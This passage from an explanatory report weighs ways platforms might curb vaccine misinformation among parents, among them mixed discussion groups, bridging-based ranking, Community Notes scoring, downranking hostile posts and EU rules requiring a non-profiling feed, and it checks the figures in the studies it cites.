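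Views can also soften from either end of the scale. A mother who was certain she would vaccinate her baby and is now only fairly sure has softened as much as a committed opponent who moves the same distance the other way. Loomba and colleagues counted a loss of certainty like hers, about Covid vaccines, as a harm of misinformation.

A test of the scheme on vaccines should therefore report the two sides separately. Suppose 100 opponents and 100 supporters take part, and both groups move 1 point towards the middle. Their views have become more moderate, but average support for vaccination hasn't changed. Whether more babies get vaccinated then depends on how many parents on each side were close to changing their decision.

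### From a conversation to a whole network

To estimate the scheme's potential large-scale effect, the researchers simulated repeated discussions on their map of Facebook pages. The latest version, by Illari and colleagues, starts from the 333 anti-vaccine, 467 neutral and 174 pro-vaccine pages that remained in June 2025. It treats each page as a single participant and each round as an hour of discussion. Half of the pages that change do so within about 11 rounds, and the last after about 38. The researchers conclude that widespread moderation could happen within weeks.

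The paper says that roughly a third of anti-vaccine pages become neutral, but its own count is almost 90 of 333, or about 27%. It also calls the end of the process "full network neutralization", although about 245 anti-vaccine pages remain.

In the average case, about 88 of the 174 pro-vaccine pages become neutral too. Anti-vaccine pages would then outnumber pro-vaccine pages by nearly 3 to 1, up from about 2 to 1. Parents already lacked pro-vaccine sources, so this could leave them worse off. In their "better case", the researchers assume that only anti-vaccine pages can change, but they don't explain how real discussions would persuade only one side.

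The simulation can't test whether discussion moderates views, because that effect is built into it. A page's chance of becoming neutral depends only on whether it is placed in a mixed group, and discussion never makes a page more extreme or turns a neutral page against vaccines.

The pilots measured changes in people, and it takes another assumption to get from people to pages. Restrepo, Moreno and colleagues refer to experiments suggesting that a whole community can change its position once about 25% of its members are committed to a new one. The average anti-vaccine page on the original map had about 15,000 followers, so 3,750 of them would have to change. If a third of participants did so, the number of followers who would have to take part is:

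3,750 ÷ ⅓ = 11,250

For almost 90 pages, that comes to about a million people. Even this may be too few, because someone with a slightly milder view isn't necessarily committed to a neutral one.

Managers decide what a page posts, so changing one manager's mind might matter more than changing the minds of thousands of followers. But managers of anti-vaccine pages are probably among the hardest people to persuade, and the pilots didn't test anyone in a comparable position. Illari and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme still needs to be tested on a whole population.

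### What an undecided parent would hear

A mixed group could also expose undecided parents to misinformation they would not otherwise have seen. If Facebook chose the other four members of the mother's group at random from the followers on the map, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one followed an anti-vaccine page. A group designed to include all sides would always have such a member. Removing posts or pages wouldn't protect her, because the false claims would come from a person in a private conversation that Facebook had arranged.

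A parent might be influenced by a discussion even if she never joined in. At a third event, in 2021, 617 people from American colleges and universities discussed political and economic reforms. Goyal and colleagues studied the transcripts and rated how far each statement supported the proposal under discussion, from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour). When the average rating in a group was 1 point higher, its members' support for the proposal rose by an extra 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among members who had said nothing about that proposal, support rose by an extra 1.2 points.

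This link was stronger when speakers justified their positions well, while new ideas made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people respond to well-reasoned arguments. But the AI model rated justifications by checking for "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", so a woman's story about her baby screaming all night after his vaccines could score highly.

The event had no control group, so the discussion may not have caused these changes. People might have made up their minds from the briefing materials and then voiced those views in the discussion. Still, the result is a reason to worry about unmoderated groups in which one confident opponent of vaccines does most of the talking. Activists could also join many groups under different names.

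However, a mixed group might give some parents a more balanced discussion than they would otherwise get. The parenting pages on the map had far more links with anti-vaccine pages than with pro-vaccine ones. A mother who already sees many anti-vaccine posts would hear from people who disagree with those posts and could ask them questions. The risk is greatest for a mother who has seen no such posts, so Facebook could invite only parents who already follow anti-vaccine pages or belong to groups like Crunchy Moms. It would then need pro-vaccine volunteers to keep the groups mixed.

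Before offering the groups widely, Facebook could randomly assign consenting parents to discuss either vaccines or an unrelated subject, such as screen time, and ask them about vaccination several weeks later. Researchers would need to analyze the parents who were undecided at the start separately. Detecting a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in these parents' willingness to vaccinate would take about 1,570 of them in each half of the trial, and more to account for members of the same group influencing one another.

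Another option is to put someone in the group whose job is to help. Abroms, Koban and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic Engagement With the COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitant in Private Facebook Groups*, ran a randomised trial with people hesitant about Covid vaccines. They saw social media as a chance for public health practitioners to talk directly with such people. GW Today's *Want to Change Attitudes on Vaccination?* (2023) reports that sharing information with empathy and without judgment helped soften entrenched attitudes. The trial is closer to the problem parents face than a discussion of a peace agreement, although it concerned Covid vaccines rather than routine childhood ones.

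Small anonymous groups are harder to run on a large scale because they depend on trained people. Vaccine Talk, the mothers' group that requires members to back up their claims on request, relies on volunteers instead. A similar rule in mixed groups would give an undecided mother some way to check a frightening story, but a moderator would have to enforce it, and members would need more than an hour to find their sources.

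## Ranking feeds by goals other than engagement

A platform can also change what parents see by changing the formula that scores each post, without deleting posts or arranging discussions. It could lower the scores of hostile or low-quality posts, raise the scores of posts that users say they value or that people on opposing sides both like, or limit reshares and posts from strangers.

The table applies these changes to the two vaccine posts from the earlier example: the nurse's explanation of the six-month vaccines and the alarming story about a baby who screamed all night. The starting scores use the higher comment weight, and the percentages are invented.

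| Change to the score | Nurse's post | Alarming post |
|---|---|---|
| None (predicted engagement only) | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Multiply by the chance that the post isn't hostile (98% and 70%) | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Add the chance that the mother would call it worth her time (70% and 25%) | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Multiply by the approval rate in the less approving camp (30% and 5%) | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Stop counting shares | 0.27 | 0.65 |
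| Cut the score by three quarters if the post is from a group she hasn't joined (here, only the alarming post) | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The hostility penalty leaves the alarming post on top, because a frightened mother asking what doctors are hiding isn't especially hostile. The nurse's post would overtake hers only if the software estimated the chance that hers is hostile at about 52% or more. Ignoring shares doesn't change the order either, because people are equally likely to share either post.

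A platform can't ask users about every post, so it would have to ask about some and train a model to predict their answers about the rest. It could also let people choose what they want more of. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and others that uses language models to let users reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. But the ranking of posts about vaccines would then depend on which ones the language model classifies as wise. People may also ask mostly for posts they already agree with, as the audit by Milli and colleagues suggested.

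### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking orders posts by approval from people who usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the aim as to increase understanding and trust across divides, not to get everyone to believe the same things.

Suppose a parenting network has 100 parents who trust vaccines and 100 who don't. One post mocks parents who skip vaccines, and another explains how to hold a baby so an injection hurts less.

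| | Likes from trusting parents | Likes from distrustful parents | Total likes | Lower approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking post | 80 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Injection tips | 40 | 35 | 75 | 35% |

The mocking post gets the most likes, but the injection tips would come first if the platform ranked posts by the lower of the two approval rates.

The choice of formula matters. A platform could instead multiply the two approval rates, which gives 0.08 for the mocking post and 0.14 for the tips. But if 20 distrustful parents liked the mocking post instead of 10, it would score 0.16 and rank above the tips, even though four fifths of distrustful parents still didn't like it.

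Ovadya and Thorburn point out that, by definition, optimising more for bridging means optimising less for engagement. They leave open how far the two goals conflict in practice, and so how much the change would cost a platform.

### How Community Notes scores a note

In the example, we know which camp each parent belongs to. X's Community Notes software has to work this out from how people have rated earlier notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the feature's original name, give the formula:

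predicted rating = μ + leniency of rater + helpfulness of note + (rater's position × note's position)

A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The baseline μ reflects how readily people in general call notes helpful. The positions are points on a line, and people who rate the same notes in the same way end up close together. The last term raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The software adjusts these numbers until the predictions fit the real ratings as well as possible.

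Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater's leniency is 0, and each rater's position is either +1 or −1. Two notes get 100 ratings each.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +1 who found it helpful | 81 of 90 (90%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Raters at −1 who found it helpful | 1 of 10 (10%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| All raters who found it helpful | 82% | 71% |
| Note's position | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.5 |

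For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 for one side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the other, which matches the ratings. Note A was rated higher overall only because most of its raters came from the side that liked it. In the 2022 version, a note needed a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to appear under a post, so only note B would have appeared.

The real software also penalises large numbers, and the penalty is five times as heavy for helpfulness scores as for positions. It therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can, and gives a note a high helpfulness score only when people at different positions approve of it.

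Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, found that people who saw notes on posts were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet those posts. In a survey, notes chosen by the software made people about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet.

X publishes notes about Covid and vaccines less often than notes overall. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 213 million ratings and allowed two kinds of disagreement instead of one. One closely resembled the split between left and right, and they interpret the other as trust in institutions, such as public health agencies. Notes about Covid and vaccines divided raters on both. X published 9.0% of these notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes and 27.2% of notes about scams.

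The second kind of disagreement seems to matter a lot. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. A note that cites a health agency could therefore appeal equally to Democrats and Republicans and still go unpublished because people who distrust the agency reject it. However, some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and the researchers inferred the link with institutional trust from the notes' topics rather than by asking raters.

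Meta has adopted Community Notes in the United States, and ICIP's *Peace in the digital age* reports that TikTok and YouTube are also trying it out. The feature may work badly in private parenting groups where nearly all members distrust vaccines, because there may be too few raters with opposing views.

### Moving hostile posts down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested a different change without needing X's permission. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds before they saw them. The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension did not change the feeds during the first three.

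A language model flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and biased judgments of politicised facts. In one experiment, a browser extension moved flagged posts down the feed. In the other, it added flagged posts that matched the participant's own politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feed order was unchanged.

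The table uses figures from an earlier version of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). It compares each treated group with its control group.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including the control group | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved or added per person per day (average) | 85 | 11 |
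| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, from 0 to 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Some very heavy users raised the average to 85 posts; the median was 22. In Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, says they "didn't remove anything" because of concerns about censorship. Participants could still reach the hostile posts by scrolling further.

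Americans' feelings towards the other party usually shift by about two points in three years. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be very small. But the opposite change to the feed had the opposite effect, which makes the result more convincing. The researchers found no lasting effect on anger, and they measured warmth only once after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long that change lasted.

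The experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* praised the method but noted that the study covered a short and heated period of an election campaign. The study also left out people who use X only on their phones. More importantly for parents, Piccardi and colleagues recruited people whose feeds contained political posts, and about a tenth of all the posts these participants saw were hostile. The software would have far fewer posts to move in a feed about baby sleep and food.

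### What calmer feeds cost

Ranking hostile posts lower may slightly reduce engagement. The early version of the study found no significant change in likes, reposts or time on X. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer drop in engagement. In an experiment with 742 participants, a browser extension hid rude or disrespectful text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, about 7% of what the treated users would have seen. These users spent 9% less time on Facebook, and saw 27% fewer adverts there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They also spent 22% more time on other sites, such as Reddit, so a platform that acts alone might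 lose users to its rivals.

The treated users' own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. If the same happened across a whole platform, there would be fewer hostile posts for everyone to see, including people whose own feeds hadn't been altered. Clementson had argued that ranking can change the supply of posts, though he worried that it makes the supply worse.

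People can use a feed more without enjoying it more. The Bluesky researchers mentioned earlier also tested a feed that ranked toxic posts and posts by extremely active users lower, and constructive posts higher. *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (Northwestern University, 2026) reports that 2,000 people used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. After the election, people with the redesigned feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based one. Bluesky's users lean left, so a feed that pleases them might not please everyone.

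### Five rankings tested for six months

The largest trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), compared five ways of changing feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five changes or to the platforms' usual ranking, from before the 2024 election until early 2025. They measured polarisation by how people felt about each party and whether they would be comfortable having friends who supported the other party.

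| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered posts containing insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties | Not significant |
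| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Diverse Approval was the ranking closest to the bridging example, but it didn't significantly reduce polarisation, and it was the only ranking that reduced time on X. These results are discouraging for bridging, although the ranking used a language model's predictions of what each party would like instead of counting real approval.

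Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 49th percentile. Stray and colleagues compare the same change to undoing two and a half years of rising polarisation, which makes it sound much larger. They expect a bigger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because their extension couldn't change feeds on phones or affect what other people posted.

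The result was significant only at the 5% level, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes. If none of the rankings had an effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one outcome would reach that level. The result is more credible because the estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction, though the rankings shared a control group, so the estimates weren't independent.

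The effect on engagement was small and varied by platform. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Despite the extra news, people in the Add News group didn't know significantly more about current events. So parents won't necessarily learn from reliable vaccine posts that a platform adds to their feeds.

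### Slowing reshares and posts from strangers

A platform can limit resharing without judging what a post says. Suppose 20 people see a post, one in ten of them reshares it, and each reshare reaches 20 new people. Every round then reaches twice as many people as the last:

20 + 40 + 80 + 160 + 320 = 620

If the platform removes the share button after the second round, the post reaches only 60 people, 90% fewer than without the limit. If only one person in 25 reshares it, five rounds reach about 67 people and two rounds reach 36, so the limit reduces its reach by less than half. The limit therefore mostly affects posts that spread fast, which could include a false story about a vaccine but also a nursery's warning that a child there has measles.

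Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds in a 2020 experiment didn't change political attitudes, but the experiment didn't measure beliefs about vaccines. Parents can get around a limit on resharing by copying the text into a new post, although the extra effort would probably stop some of them.

Recommending fewer posts from strangers would help more with a group like Crunchy Moms, whose posts Facebook put in the feeds of parents who had never joined. It would also affect a lot of harmless content, because recommended posts now make up more than a third of US Feed views. A platform could apply the limit only to health posts, but its software would have to recognise them, including those that use "V" for "vaccine".

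### Friendly posts with false advice

None of these trials measured whether people saw fewer false health claims, and there is good reason to doubt that calmer feeds would have that effect. For example, someone in the parenting network might kindly recommend a spoonful of honey for a five-month-old's cough. People of all political views give honey for coughs, but it can cause botulism, a rare and dangerous illness, in babies under one.

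If 45 of the trusting parents and 50 of the distrustful ones like the post, it beats the injection tips on total likes (95 to 75) and on the approval rate in each post's less favorable group (45% to 35%). A hostility penalty wouldn't affect it, and a tired mother might sincerely say it was worth her time. Ranking hostile posts lower could even make friendly but false advice slightly more common. If 10 of every 100 posts are hostile and 6 others contain such advice, removing the hostile ones raises the share of false advice from 6% to 6.7%.

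Bridging may work better on corrections than on the posts themselves. People on both sides would probably rate a note about honey and botulism as helpful, since neither side has a political reason to defend giving honey to infants. But someone would first have to notice the post and write the note, and by then a parent might have followed the advice.

A platform could also use signals specific to health. It might rank posts higher if they link to a children's hospital or a national health service, just as Add News relied on a list of credible news sources. Such a list might also raise the Chicago Tribune's accurate but alarming headline about a doctor's death, because the newspaper is a reputable source. It would miss the honey post, which has no link. To catch that post, software would need to compare the advice with medical guidance and take the baby's age into account.

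Someone also has to choose the sources or guidance. If a government agency chooses them, a new administration can change them. A company would face pressure from advertisers, politicians and its own users. Letting users choose seems fairer. Wojcik and colleagues cite research in which people on the left and right agreed about the quality of news sources, but Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study in which the public's credibility ratings were closer to journalism experts' ratings than to scientists'.

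A more robust approach would be to use guidance only where paediatric bodies in several countries agree, and to publish the list of guidance used so that outsiders can challenge it. The list would cover the measles vaccine and honey for babies, but leave out questions on which countries differ, such as the exact age for some doses, where parents can reasonably hear more than one answer.

### Europe's feed without profiling

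Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer users at least one version of each recommendation system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

The law doesn't require the alternative to be chronological. A platform could instead show everyone the most popular posts, which might include the honey remedy. The law also applies to group suggestions, but a list of the most popular groups could still include one like Crunchy Moms. If the mother chooses a chronological feed, she will still see everything from the groups she has joined.

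In 2023, about a quarter of the active X users in the United States recruited by Gauthier and colleagues were already using the chronological feed when the experiment began. This gives a rough idea of how many people choose such a feed, but it doesn't measure how many Europeans use the option that the law requires. Fewer people may choose it on a platform that hides it in a settings menu. Platforms have little reason to promote it, because people in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment spent much less time on those platforms once they had a chronological feed.

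Even a popular option would have a limited effect on the network as a whole. If a quarter of parents used it and it halved the misinformation they saw, total exposure would fall by an eighth, assuming they had seen as much as other parents before. The parents who switch may well be those already wary of what Facebook recommends.
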